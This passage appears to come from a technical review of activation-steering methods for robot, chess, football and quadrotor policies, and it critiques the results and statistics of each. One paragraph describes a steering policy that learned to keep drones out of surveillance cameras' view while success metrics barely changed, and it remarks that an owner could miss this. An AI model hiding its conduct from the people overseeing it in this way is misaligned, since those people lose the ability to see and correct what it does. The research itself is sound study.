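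The mechanism may also change with the strength of the edit. Grant and colleagues blended π0.5's activations with those from another task, with 35 runs at each strength.

| Share of copied activation | Completed the instructed task | Followed the recorded task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 54.3% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 97.1% |
| 75% | 14.3% | 100% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 100% |

At 25%, many runs failed without following the recorded task. This may be because a mixture of two good plans can be a bad plan. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn around an obstacle means driving straight into it. A steering vector meant to help can also fail if it is too strong, but here the weakest edit disabled the robot, while stronger ones made it repeat another task.

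## Improving a policy with directions taken from its successes and failures

Grant and colleagues could restore π0.5's missing instruction with a single direction because they had removed the instruction themselves. Someone whose robot drops one cup in three usually doesn't know what went wrong inside the network, but they do have a record of which runs succeeded. Several research groups have used such records to design interventions. All the policies below learned by imitation.

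### From recorded runs to an intervention

RoboIRS (October 2026), the method of Lei and colleagues, first records up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts of a task. π0.5 computes 1,800 vectors for every decision, so a rollout with 30 decisions yields 54,000.

The next step is to label the vectors. Labelling each one with the outcome of its rollout is simple but crude, because a robot that eventually drops a cup may have moved well until then. Lei and colleagues therefore label a failed rollout as failing only from the moment the robot's hand leaves the region it passed through in successful runs. However, a classifier trained on these labels may learn to detect that the hand is in an unusual place, which could be a consequence of the error rather than its cause.

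The simplest way to get a direction from labelled activations is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean(h in successes) − mean(h in failures)

Suppose h has only two numbers. Two activations from successful runs are (9, 8) and (11, 10), with a mean of (10, 9). Two from failed runs are (6, 3) and (8, 7), with a mean of (7, 5). The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the running policy now produces h = (8, 6), which has length 10, a strength of α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as h:

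h + α(‖h‖/‖v‖)v = (8, 6) + 0.1 × (10/5) × (3, 4) = (8.6, 6.8)

The result is closer to the mean of the successful runs, but the robot does better only if later layers use these numbers in the right way. If the second number only tracks how long the run has lasted, most of the edit won't help.

RoboIRS gets its direction from a linear classifier, which estimates the probability of failure as

P(failure | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

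Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and w then serves as the steering vector. In the example, the averages differ by 3 in the first number and by 4 in the second. If the second number also varied widely from run to run, it would still be the larger component of the mean difference, but a classifier would give more weight to the first.

Lei and colleagues also use the classifiers to help choose where to steer. They train one for each combination of layer and action token, then measure its AUC on held-out rollouts. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random failing activation higher than a random successful one. The classifiers averaged 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They steer the token with the highest AUC in each of the 18 layers, and only during the last of the ten passes that refine a plan.

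Choosing the edit's strength and sign requires new rollouts for every candidate setting, because a recording cannot show what the robot would have done under a different edit. Lei and colleagues try five strengths from 0.03 to 0.20, with 20 rollouts each. If success only falls as the strength grows, they try the opposite sign. Tuning a task takes 100 or more rollouts, several times as many as finding the direction. They measure the final success rate on another 150 rollouts.

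### What RoboIRS improved

The tests used LIBERO-PRO, which changes the scenery or the positions of objects in LIBERO's tasks. Average success over 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. Twelve tasks improved, one stayed the same, and two got worse by no more than the normal variation between runs. Lei and colleagues also tried several alternatives on the same tasks.

| Intervention on π0.5 | Average success |
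|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| One random direction | 44.0% |
| Classifier gradient applied to the planned actions | 43.6% |
| Classifier direction, worst token in each layer | 52.7% |
| Classifier direction, random token in each layer | 57.3% |
| Generating 16 plans and choosing the one with the best score | 58.6% |
| Mean difference, token with the highest AUC | 62.6% |
| Classifier direction, token with the highest AUC | 66.2% |

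The result for the random direction shows that a push of the right size is not enough. The mean difference achieved most of the gain when applied at the sites the classifiers had selected, so the classifiers' main contribution may be to locate those sites. The two directions gave very different results on individual tasks. The mean difference reached 94% and the classifier direction 68% when the robot had to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, but they reached 16% and 73% when it had to put milk in a basket.

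The same method helped with both kinds of error that Lei and colleagues had identified. The success rate rose by an average of 24.9 percentage points in tasks where the robot mostly made wrong choices and by 19.1 points where it mostly moved imprecisely. On a physical arm working against an unfamiliar background, steering raised successes from 12 to 22 out of 50 attempts at removing a memory module, and from 6 to 16 out of 50 attempts at unplugging a USB connector.

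Cosmos Policy improved from 35.4% to 55.4% across eight tasks, but Lei and colleagues also had to choose how to convert w back to the original scale, because they had trained its classifier on rescaled activations. Of the two reasonable conversions, one worked better on five tasks and the other on three.

These averages cover only tasks on which the unsteered π0.5 succeeded roughly 10% to 85% of the time, because Lei and colleagues needed both successes and failures. They left out whole groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the policy almost always failed or almost always succeeded. The 22-point gain therefore applies to unreliable skills and is not an estimate of the gain on the whole benchmark.

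Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial, and their choices cast doubt on the idea that steering moves the policy toward success. The classifier predicts failure, so subtracting w should help. But in six of the 15 simulated tasks and both physical ones, they added w, which moves the activations toward what the classifier labels as failure. Those six simulated tasks improved by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the other nine.

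Lei and colleagues suggest that w represents a quantity that successful behaviour needs in the right amount, with some tasks needing more of it and others less. This is plausible, but it means that the labels identify a line to search along, not which direction to move. A contrast between outcomes can also provably miss the decision that produced them.

The AUC partly predicted where steering would fail. It was 0.70, 0.82 and 0.83 in the three tasks that did not improve, compared with an average of 0.90 at the selected sites. The task with the lowest AUC was putting a bowl on a plate after objects had changed places. Its own vector did not help, but a vector from the same task with changed scenery raised its success rate from 62% to 86% on one set of starting conditions. In both versions, most failures occurred because the robot grasped the bowl inaccurately.

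### Filtering with conceptors

A steering vector shifts every activation along one line. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* uses a matrix, called a conceptor, that shrinks some directions more than others. To compute it, Miao and colleagues take a set of activations, subtract their mean, and calculate the covariance matrix R, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The conceptor is

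C = R(R + kI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and k is a constant. In a direction where the variance is λ, C multiplies the activation by λ/(λ + k). With k = 1, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9 and a variance of 0.11 gives about 0.1.

Miao and colleagues compute one conceptor from successful rollouts, C₊, and one from failed rollouts, C₋. They then combine them to keep the directions that vary in successes but not in failures:

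C = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

If a direction has a factor of 0.9 in C₊ and 0.1 in C₋, the combined factor is 0.82. If it has 0.9 in both, the combined factor is only 0.10. The running policy's activation becomes

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

where β sets the strength. In over 90% of the cases that Miao and colleagues list, the best β was 0.1 or 0.3. At β = 0.1, the two example directions keep 98% and 91% of their size, so the edit is gentle.

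The results below are average success rates. "One gate" uses the same matrix at every refinement pass, and "gate per pass" uses a separate matrix for each. Like π0.5, Diffusion Policy turns random noise into actions in several passes, but it has no language model.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Mean difference | Successes only | One gate | Gate per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | 47% | 63% | 76% | 80% |
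| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 56% | 55% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 39% | 45% | 46% |

Using failures as well as successes clearly helped on LIBERO, but it made no consistent difference for the two VLAs in RoboCasa, where every episode has a different kitchen. Miao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it consistently helps.

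COAST raised π0.5's success rate on a physical arm by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials per task. The success rate for closing a microwave reached 46%, even though the data contained only one successful rollout.

The simulated gains are probably too high, because the reported success rates seem to come from the same rollouts used to choose the settings. Miao and colleagues say that they chose settings on 15 rollouts per task and measured success on 30 new ones. But all 30 steered success rates that they list for π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of one fifteenth. If each rate came from 30 rollouts, about half would be odd multiples of one thirtieth. The caption to a table that repeats the GR00T results also describes those results as the best of a sweep with 15 rollouts per setting.

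Picking the best of several small samples produces apparent gains by luck. In MetaWorld, a set of simpler table-top tasks, Miao and colleagues tried nine settings per method on each of 26 tasks. If none of the nine had any effect, the best would still beat the true success rate by about 15 percentage points on average. The reported gains were 23 to 25 points.

A control experiment suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. It used a gate with the same shrinkage factors as the real one but applied them to random directions. At its best settings, this random gate averaged 55% success over the 26 tasks, compared with 58% without steering and 80% for the real gate in the same comparison. But it had large effects on some tasks. On the ten tasks for which Miao and colleagues list individual results, it averaged 61%, compared with 36% without steering and 79% for the real gate. For hammering,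 it raised success from 33% to 80%.

One possible reason is that both gates shrink h in almost every direction. The real gate preserves only about 1% of directions, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies nearly all the others by about 0.9, and the random gate does the same. This general shrinkage changes the balance between this layer's output and what later layers add. A control that multiplied h by 0.9 would show how much of the gain comes from the shrinkage.

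"Steering toward success" is also a misleading description because Miao and colleagues subtract each group's own mean before computing the conceptors. This discards the difference between the group means, which a steering vector would use. The gate depends on how activations vary within each group and has no target point to pull them toward. Miao and colleagues show that activations in steered successes resemble those in ordinary successes, but successful robots receive similar observations, which would make their activations similar whatever caused the success.

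Their claim that a conceptor from one task often works on another needs rechecking. They report that conceptors from other tasks raised success rates on two LIBERO tasks by 80 and 67 percentage points. But they give unsteered success rates of 60% and 80% for those tasks, so both gains would bring the success rate above 100%.

### Adjusting the edit by feedback

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, July 2026) presents WA-LQR, a method for world-action models (WAMs) such as Cosmos Policy. WA-LQR measures the activation first and then corrects only the shortfall, whereas a fixed vector makes the same change whether or not a correction is needed.

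They disturb the robot in three ways: by turning the camera, moving the gripper's starting position, or adding random noise to the images. For the camera and the noise, they compare activations from normal and disturbed inputs. For the gripper, they compare successful and failed rollouts, both with the gripper displaced. They keep the 64 dimensions in which these differences are largest, and let v be the average difference, scaled to length 1. If z is the activation in those dimensions, v · z measures how strongly the desired feature is present, and the error is

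e = target − v · z

The correction is proportional to e. With a target of 5 and a proportionality factor of 0.5, an activation that measures 2 gets a correction of +1.5, one that measures 5 gets none, and one that measures 6 gets −0.5.

WA-LQR sets the proportionality factors with a standard technique from control engineering, the linear quadratic regulator. At layer l, let δₗ be the gap between the activation and its target and uₗ the edit. The method approximates the effect on the next layer by

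δₗ₊₁ ≈ Aₗδₗ + Bₗuₗ

and chooses the edits that minimise the sum over layers of δₗᵀQδₗ + uₗᵀRuₗ. Q sets the price of missing the target and R the price of a large edit. The feedback thus operates from layer to layer while the network computes its actions. It does not check whether the robot's last movement worked, although the next observation will reflect that.

The table gives average success rates under each disturbance. In many of these tests, the direction came from a different task than the one the robot performed.

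| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed strength | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | Camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
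| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

WA-LQR helped the first two models but had no clear effect on LingBot-VA, where each average comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of about 5 points. Fixed-strength steering lowered LingBot-VA's success under image noise by 21 points. Borrowing directions from other tasks does not fully explain this drop, because success also fell from 85% to 55% in the one task that used its own direction for image noise.

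Hong and colleagues had expected LingBot-VA to be hard to steer. For each model, they reduced the activations to three dimensions and tried to separate the two groups with a plane. They needed to reduce the dimensions first because a plane can almost always separate a few samples in a space of thousands of dimensions, even if the labels are meaningless. (Lei and colleagues dealt with the same problem by testing their classifiers on held-out rollouts.) They scored the plane with the hinge loss, the average of

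max(0, 1 − y(w · x + b))

where x is an activation in the three dimensions, y is +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and w and b define the plane. The loss is 0 for a perfect separation and about 1 for guessing. It was low for many tasks in Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT but high in LingBot-VA, and across tasks and models a higher loss went with a smaller benefit from steering.

A geometric reason to expect this is that if a plane separates normal activations from disturbed ones, a single shift can move the disturbed ones to the normal side. If the groups are mixed together, the same shift will move some activations toward where they should be and others farther away.

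The groups may also be mixed together because the disturbance hardly affects the model, which leaves little to repair. This could explain part of the image noise result, since LingBot-VA succeeded 59% of the time without steering and Cosmos Policy only 27%. It does not explain the camera result, where the two models had similar success rates without steering. Separability is a promising test to run before steering, but three models are too few to show that it is dependable.

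COAST gained most in tasks where successes and failures overlapped, which seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' results. But Miao and colleagues measured whether successes and failures vary in the same directions, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they occupy different regions. If the two groups form long, thin, parallel clouds of points that lie side by side, they overlap completely by COAST's measure, even though a plane can separate them perfectly.

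### Damping departures from expert activations

*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (Lee, 2026) needs no failed runs. It replays the original training demonstrations through the trained policy and records the activations as a reference for what the hidden representation should look like. While the policy runs, the method reduces deviations from that reference.

In a policy for fitting a square nut onto a peg, 29 of 512 dimensions contained 90% of the variation in the expert activations. But the important directions differed between regions of the latent space, so a single linear filter would suit none of them perfectly. Lee therefore trains an invertible network Φ that converts h into new coordinates z = Φ(h), in which the expert activations fit a simple bell curve along each axis. The method then replaces each coordinate zᵢ with

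zᵢ · aᵢ/(aᵢ + k)

where aᵢ is the variance of the expert activations along that axis, and converts the result back with Φ⁻¹. This is the same rule that a conceptor uses, applied in curved coordinates. With k = 0.3, a coordinate with a variance of 3 keeps 91% of its value and one with a variance of 0.03 keeps 9%. "Diffeomorphic" means that the conversion is smooth in both directions.

Lee tested four simulated tasks with random noise added to the observations, using 300 episodes per condition. Smoothing, which averages up to five recent action predictions, does not change the hidden representation.

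| Task | Noisy, unsteered | Noisy, steered | Noisy, smoothing only | Clean, unsteered | Clean, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 39.7% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Transport | 37.3% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Can | 55.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Coffee | 67.0% | 73.0% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

Steering helped in all four tasks under noise, but smoothing did better in two of them. Steering also lowered success on Transport when there was no noise. It is uncertain whether curved coordinates work better than linear ones. In a direct comparison on Square, the success rate was 50.3% with curved coordinates and 44.0% with linear ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0 to 12.7 points.

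Another of Lee's comparisons shows why making activations resemble an expert's is not enough. When he replaced each activation with its nearest neighbour among the recorded expert activations, success on Square fell from 39.7% to 25.0% under noise and from 79.0% to 53.7% without noise. An activation from another moment in another demonstration may be normal but lack details of the present scene.

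The method also leaves the most damaging noise largely in place. Lee measured how the noisy observations changed z, then added only part of that change at every step of an otherwise clean run. Noise in the 29 coordinates with the most expert variation reduced success on Square to 47.7%, compared with 74.7% for noise in the other 483. The method mostly preserves the 29 coordinates because the policy depends on them, so it cannot remove much of the noise they contain. When Lee added the noise only at the first step, success stayed at about 80% in both cases, which suggests that this policy can recover from a single disturbance of this size but not from a constant one.

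### How success changes with strength

Hong and colleagues ran Cosmos Policy under image noise with a fixed steering vector at nine strengths, and averaged the results over five tasks.

| Strength | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 0.02 | 36.2% |
| 0.05 | 50.8% |
| 0.075 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 67.4% |
| 0.15 | 32.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.0% |

The 67.3% for fixed-strength steering in the earlier comparison is the peak of this curve. Someone who had to choose the strength beforehand would probably do worse, because doubling the best value makes the robot fail every time.

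Overshooting alone cannot explain the whole decline. Suppose noise shifts one feature away from its proper value, and a strength of 0.10 shifts it back exactly. At 0.20, the feature would be as far off as with no steering, but in the opposite direction. If errors in either direction were equally harmful, the success rate would return to about 27%. It fell to zero, so the vector probably also changes things the noise had not disturbed, or pushes the activations off-distribution.

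The effect of strength also varies by task. At a strength of 0.15, one of the five tasks still had a success rate of 80%, while three others had fallen below 20%. Lei and colleagues found that as strength increased, performance improved steadily on some tasks, got steadily worse on some, and peaked in the middle of the range on others. Using a single strength for all tasks would therefore give up part of the gain they report.

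Lee's method is less sensitive to the choice of k. On Square under noise, success was 50.7% at k = 0.1, peaked at 53.3% at k = 0.4, and fell to 48.0% at k = 1.0. The average length of the low-variance coordinates shrank from 2.3 to 0.3 as k increased, so beyond the peak the activations looked steadily more typical while the robot did slightly worse. The decline may be gentle because shrinking a coordinate can at most remove it, whereas an added vector can grow without limit.

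### Recovering a skill or adding one

Miao and colleagues conclude in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* that VLAs already contain the relevant knowledge and fail because they do not retrieve it when generating actions. A fixed vector or gate is too simple to describe a new skill such as opening a drawer, so the steered robot's competence must come mostly from the network's existing weights.

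But a small correction unrelated to retrieval can also improve a policy. Suppose a new camera angle makes a robot close its gripper a centimetre too high on average, so it succeeds only when random variation brings the hand low enough. A vector that lowers every grasp by a centimetre would greatly increase success, even if nothing in the network represented the correct height. This would also explain why Lei and colleagues had to add their vector in some tasks and subtract it in others. Comparing their method with a constant correction to the robot's actions, tuned with the same number of rollouts, would show whether changing the hidden representation offers anything more.

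Choosing the wrong object looks more like a failure to use a skill the policy already has. When the soup and butter had swapped places, π0.5 put the soup in the basket 39% of the time without steering and 90% with it. The policy could evidently handle both objects, and the steering vector affected which one it took.

Even here, the vector may have encoded a place instead of an object. Lei and colleagues also applied it to a version of the task with different scenery, where the objects presumably had not moved. Success was 46%, compared with 59% without steering. They attribute the drop to a different confusion, between the soup and salad dressing. But a vector that pushed the arm toward the soup's new position would also lower success once the soup was back in its old one. Testing the same vector with the soup in several new places would distinguish the two explanations.

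COAST's largest gains on LIBERO may not count as recovery. Fully trained VLAs succeed so often on this benchmark that Miao and colleagues used a version of π0.5 that had completed only 2,000 of 30,000 training steps. Steering therefore improved a skill the network was still learning, which more training would have improved anyway. The RoboCasa results are more relevant to a robot in use because they come from fully trained policies.

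Miao and colleagues came closest to testing whether a skill can be added in an experiment on four MetaWorld tasks where π0-FAST failed all 16 attempts. Because there were no successes to learn from, they used a gate that only suppressed directions typical of failure. At the best settings, the success rate rose to 38% for turning a dial, 12% for pulling a handle and 6% for picking an object out of a hole, but stayed at zero for assembly.

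Sixteen failures in a row do not prove that a policy cannot do a task, because a policy that succeeds 17% of the time would still fail all 16 attempts about one time in 20. The two smaller gains were only two successes and one success, so they could easily be luck. The six successes with the dial are harder to dismiss, but it would take a few hundred unsteered attempts to find out whether the policy could already turn it occasionally.

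## Improving a policy with interventions learned from reward

Successful and failed rollouts show how each run ended, but not which action decided the outcome. Poupart and colleagues argue that subtracting the activations of one group from those of the other can miss that action. Their alternative, Policy Gradient Steering (PGS, July 2026), computes a direction from a reward. Other researchers use reward to train a small network that chooses a new edit at every step.

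The football and quadrotor policies described below were trained with reinforcement learning. The chess network and most of the robot policies were trained by imitation, though one group trained its robot policies further on reward.

### When a contrast misses the decision

The gridworld has an upper and a lower route to the same goal. Suppose an agent reaches the fork twice, and goes up the first time and down the second. A feed-forward policy computes h from the current observation alone, so h is the same both times:

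h_up − h_down = h − h = 0

The network outputs a probability for each action, and a random draw outside the network picks one. The activations first differ at the next step, when the agent is on a different square.

Methods such as the mean difference average over whole rollouts, so they usually produce a vector, but it may reflect where the agent went rather than what caused it to go there. For example, the policy moves right 91% of the time on the first square of the upper route. A vector that made the fork resemble that square might therefore encourage the agent to move right at the fork, where it has to go up.

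Memory can weaken this objection. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. Nobody told the models where an agent was heading, but a linear probe could read the destination from their activations, and it became more accurate as the agent moved. Two runs can therefore pass through the same square with different activations because they have different destinations. However, if the two runs have been identical up to the fork, the model's memory of them is identical, and the difference between their activations is still zero.

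Random noise inside the network weakens the objection further. π0.5 starts each plan from random numbers, so two rollouts with the same image and instruction have different activations while the plan is forming, and those differences partly determine the action. This may be why outcome contrasts such as RoboIRS helped π0.5 but, as Poupart and colleagues found, similar methods did almost nothing in the gridworld. Robot failures also often start from different scenes than successes, so a contrast can detect a difference before the decision. However, the resulting vector could then record which scenes are difficult.

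### From a reward to a direction

To use PGS, someone first writes a temporary reward for the behaviour they want. In the gridworld, this is +1 for reaching the goal by the upper route and −1 for the lower one. The method then looks for the small change to h that increases the expected return fastest. For a single decision, the expected return is the sum of π(a|o)G(a) over all actions a, where G(a) is the return that follows action a. Its gradient with respect to h is

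Σₐ G(a) ∇π(a|o) = Σₐ π(a|o) G(a) ∇log π(a|o)

because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇π/π. The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the policy already takes, so recorded rollouts are enough to estimate it. PGS averages over all recorded steps:

v = mean of ρₜ (Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|oₜ)

Gₜ is the discounted return from step t onward. The baseline b, such as the average return, makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The factor ρₜ is 1 if the recordings come from the policy itself. If they come from another policy, ρₜ partly corrects for the difference in how often the two policies choose each action.

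Suppose the agent at the fork can only go up, with probability 0.43, or down, with probability 0.57, and that h feeds directly into the output layer. Let d be the weights for "up" minus the weights for "down". The gradient of the log-probability is 0.57d for going up and −0.43d for going down. Multiplying by the rewards of +1 and −1 gives 0.57d and 0.43d, so both runs push in the same direction. Their average, weighted by how often each action occurs, is

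0.43 × 0.57d + 0.57 × 0.43d ≈ 0.49d

The same two runs gave a contrast of zero.

In a feed-forward network, adding a fixed vector to h is the same as changing a bias, so PGS amounts to one step of ordinary policy-gradient training on that bias.

### How the method sets the strength

Poupart and colleagues choose the strength by deciding how much the action probabilities may change. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For small edits,

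KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

where F is the average of ∇log π(∇log π)ᵀ. The quantity vᵀFv is the average of (v · ∇log π)², so it is large when the action probabilities are sensitive to movement along v. Setting the KL divergence equal to a budget ε gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

With ε = 0.1 and vᵀFv = 0.05, the intervention strength is α = √(0.2/0.05) = 2. If the policy were four times as sensitive, with vᵀFv = 0.2, α would be 1.

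When there are two actions, a budget of 0.1 is enough to raise the probability of one from 0.43 to about 0.65. But the budget is an average over many situations, so an edit can have a larger effect at the fork if it has little effect elsewhere.

Unlike the tuning of RoboIRS, this rule requires no new rollouts. In the gridworld it was accurate, with a measured change of 0.097 for a budget of 0.1. But it only limits how much the policy changes and does not show whether the change is an improvement. It also measures single decisions, not how their effects accumulate in a closed loop.

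### Route choice in the gridworld

Poupart and colleagues trained the gridworld policy only to reach the goal, then tried to steer it toward each route. For the results below, they used separate validation data to choose each method's strength. The path lengths were measured when steering toward the upper route.

| Method | Upper route, when preferred | Lower route, when preferred | Path length |
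|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 | 4.36 |
| Mean difference | 0.41 | 0.52 | 4.33 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
| PGS | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 | 4.59 |

PGS used the same vector for both routes, adding it for one and subtracting it for the other. The paths stayed short, so the agent was still competent. With the strength rule instead of validation data, PGS reached 0.80 and fine-tuning reached 0.83. PGS reached 0.82 with only one demonstration of each route.

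COAST made the two routes about equally likely, regardless of which one it was supposed to favour. This may be another effect of COAST shrinking h overall, which could weaken the policy's preferences without reversing them.

PGS edited two layers in this comparison and the contrastive methods edited one, but the extra layer does not explain the result, because PGS still reached 0.81 when it edited only the layer the others used. The choice of task matters more, because both groups of rollouts succeeded and differed only in their route, whereas COAST was designed to separate successes from failures. The gridworld result shows that contrasts can fail for the reason Poupart and colleagues give, but it does not show how often this happens in robots.

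### Chess tactics and football passes

In the chess experiments, Poupart and colleagues steered Maia, the network that imitates human players, toward three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. For each tactic, they fitted a vector on 40 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other. They measured how much the log-probability of the correct move increased on new puzzles.

| Method | Numbers stored for three tactics | Gain from the matching edit | Gain from all three edits |
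|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 |
| LoRA | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 |
| PGS | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 |

Like PGS, ReFT edits the hidden representation h, but it learns an edit that varies with h. A gain of 0.403 multiplies the typical probability of the correct move by about 1.5, and a gain of 0.804 by 2.2. The ranking of the methods changed when Poupart and colleagues repeated the test on versions of Maia that imitate weaker and stronger players, so PGS is best described as about equal to the others.

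They conclude that the three vectors reinforce each other, but the vectors may instead have much the same effect. Each had a KL budget of 0.1. By the approximation above, three unrelated vectors would change the policy by about 0.3, and three identical ones, which triple the strength, by about 0.9. The measured change was 0.69. A shared tendency to prefer sharp, puzzle-like moves would produce this pattern, and so would the larger total change that three budgets allow. Applying the fork vector alone to all the puzzles, at a strength that also changes the policy by 0.69, would show how much the other two contribute.

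In Google Research Football, the original team often won the ball back but averaged only 6 completed passes per match. With a reward for completed passes, PGS raised this to 29.8 and LoRA to 32.0, while fine-tuning and a random vector had no clear effect. Under PGS, attempted passes rose from 12.8 to 64.0, so passing accuracy stayed at about 47%. The average goal difference moved from +0.2 to −0.4, which is well within the variation over five matches.

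The other football results are less encouraging. Poupart and colleagues tried three rewards on four teams, fitting each vector to the team's own matches. The rewarded behaviour increased relative to the unsteered teams in only five of the 12 combinations. One team's completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2 under a vector meant to increase them. Some of these changes are probably noise because there were so few matches, but a reward does not guarantee a useful direction.

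Part of the difficulty is deciding which actions deserve credit. The team that rarely passed completed 29.8 passes with a discount factor of 0.25, which credits an action mainly for rewards that come soon afterwards. With a factor of 1, which credits an action equally for all later rewards, the team completed 7.2, about the same as without steering. Similarly, when a robot receives a single reward at the end of a long task, every action in a successful run gets nearly the same credit, so it may take many runs to identify the useful ones.

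### Learning a different edit for each situation

A fixed vector can favour passing or a particular route, but it cannot make a drone move left when its teammate is on the left and right when its teammate is on the right, because that requires an edit that depends on the situation. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, and Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, each train a second, smaller policy whose actions are edits to the first.

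Yu and colleagues' method, ZPRL, steers robot policies that learned by imitation. It compresses the features that the policy extracts from its observation into a vector z, usually of 8 to 32 numbers, then expands z again before the policy generates its actions. Training encourages z to keep the information needed to reproduce the demonstrated actions and to discard the rest. With the original policy frozen, a small network learns a correction Δz:

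z′ = z + λΔz

The small network receives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. One correction to z affects a whole sequence of planned movements, which the original policy still generates.

On the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, the unsteered policy succeeded from 37.3% of 150 starting layouts. ZPRL reached 98.7%, and Policy Decorator, which learns corrections to the robot's actions instead, reached 90.7%. The robot also moved more smoothly with ZPRL, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 19.7 m/s³, compared with 32.3 m/s³ for Policy Decorator. Across eight simulated tasks, the two methods reached similar final success rates, but ZPRL generally needed less practice.

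The size of the correction mattered here too. In a separate set of training runs on the same task, the final success rate was 86% with λ = 0.10, 98% with λ = 0.20 and 74% with λ = 0.50. Correcting the original features without compressing them was consistently less effective. On four tasks with physical robot arms, including flipping a model egg and putting banknotes into a wallet, ZPRL raised the success rate by an average of 33.7 percentage points.

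CLAE, the method of Das and colleagues, steers a quadrotor policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly to a goal without collisions. It uses a sparse autoencoder to represent one layer's activations as a set of features, and selects those most correlated with the behaviour of interest. At each step, a steering policy chooses a gain m and an offset c for each selected feature ℓ:

ℓ′ = mℓ + c

The decoder converts the edited features back into activations, which the frozen policy turns into rotor thrusts. Das and colleagues simulated eight quadrotors among obstacles and trained one steering policy to follow a given speed profile and another to keep groups of four in a square.

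| Method | Speed error (m/s) | Robots reaching goal safely | Formation error | Robots reaching goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.322 | 88.8% | 0.280 | 99.7% |
| Fixed shift along one feature | 0.305 | 88.2% | 0.466 | 0.0% |
| Learned correction to actions | 0.269 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 94.4% |
| CLAE, offsets only | 0.129 | 85.7% | 0.096 | 81.4% |
| CLAE, gains and offsets | 0.085 | 89.9% | 0.086 | 99.4% |

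The fixed shift failed badly at formation flying, which is expected if the right edit depends on where the other robots are. CLAE also did far better than the learned correction to the rotor commands, which was trained with the same reward and the same amount of practice. Together with ZPRL's smaller advantage over Policy Decorator, this result is the best evidence so far that editing a hidden representation can improve a policy more than adjusting its actions directly.

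The size of CLAE's advantage is less certain because its training was sensitive to design choices. When Das and colleagues drew the edits from a Gaussian distribution instead of a beta distribution, only 2.6% of formation flights were free of collisions. Letting the steering policy edit all 30 activations instead of selected features reduced the share of robots reaching the goal safely to 12.7%. A better choice might likewise have greatly improved one of the methods CLAE beat.

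A third steering policy learned to avoid surveillance cameras, which were absent from the original training. It cut the number of times cameras detected a robot from 3,597 to 1,151 per episode, while the share of robots reaching their goals safely fell only from 92.4% to 91.2%. An owner who checked only whether the robots arrived safely could easily miss this redirection. The frozen policy supplied the flying skills, but the steering policy also received the distances to the camera zones, which the frozen policy could not observe. The new behaviour therefore came from the two policies together, so it does not show that the original policy had already learned to avoid cameras.

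Das and colleagues also ran the formation controller on small physical quadrotors, with all computation on board. They show example flights but give no guarantee that an edited policy will remain stable.

### Exploring with destinations instead of single moves

The steering policies in ZPRL and CLAE have to discover useful edits by trial and error, which becomes very hard when the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. Kobayashi and colleagues address this with "internal RL", in which each edit remains applied until the agent reaches an intermediate destination.

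They used their sequence models as the frozen policy in two environments, a gridworld and a simulated four-legged robot. The first step was to test whether an edit could send the agent to a chosen colour. They trained a matrix U for each colour, and changed the activation e partway through the network to

e + Ue

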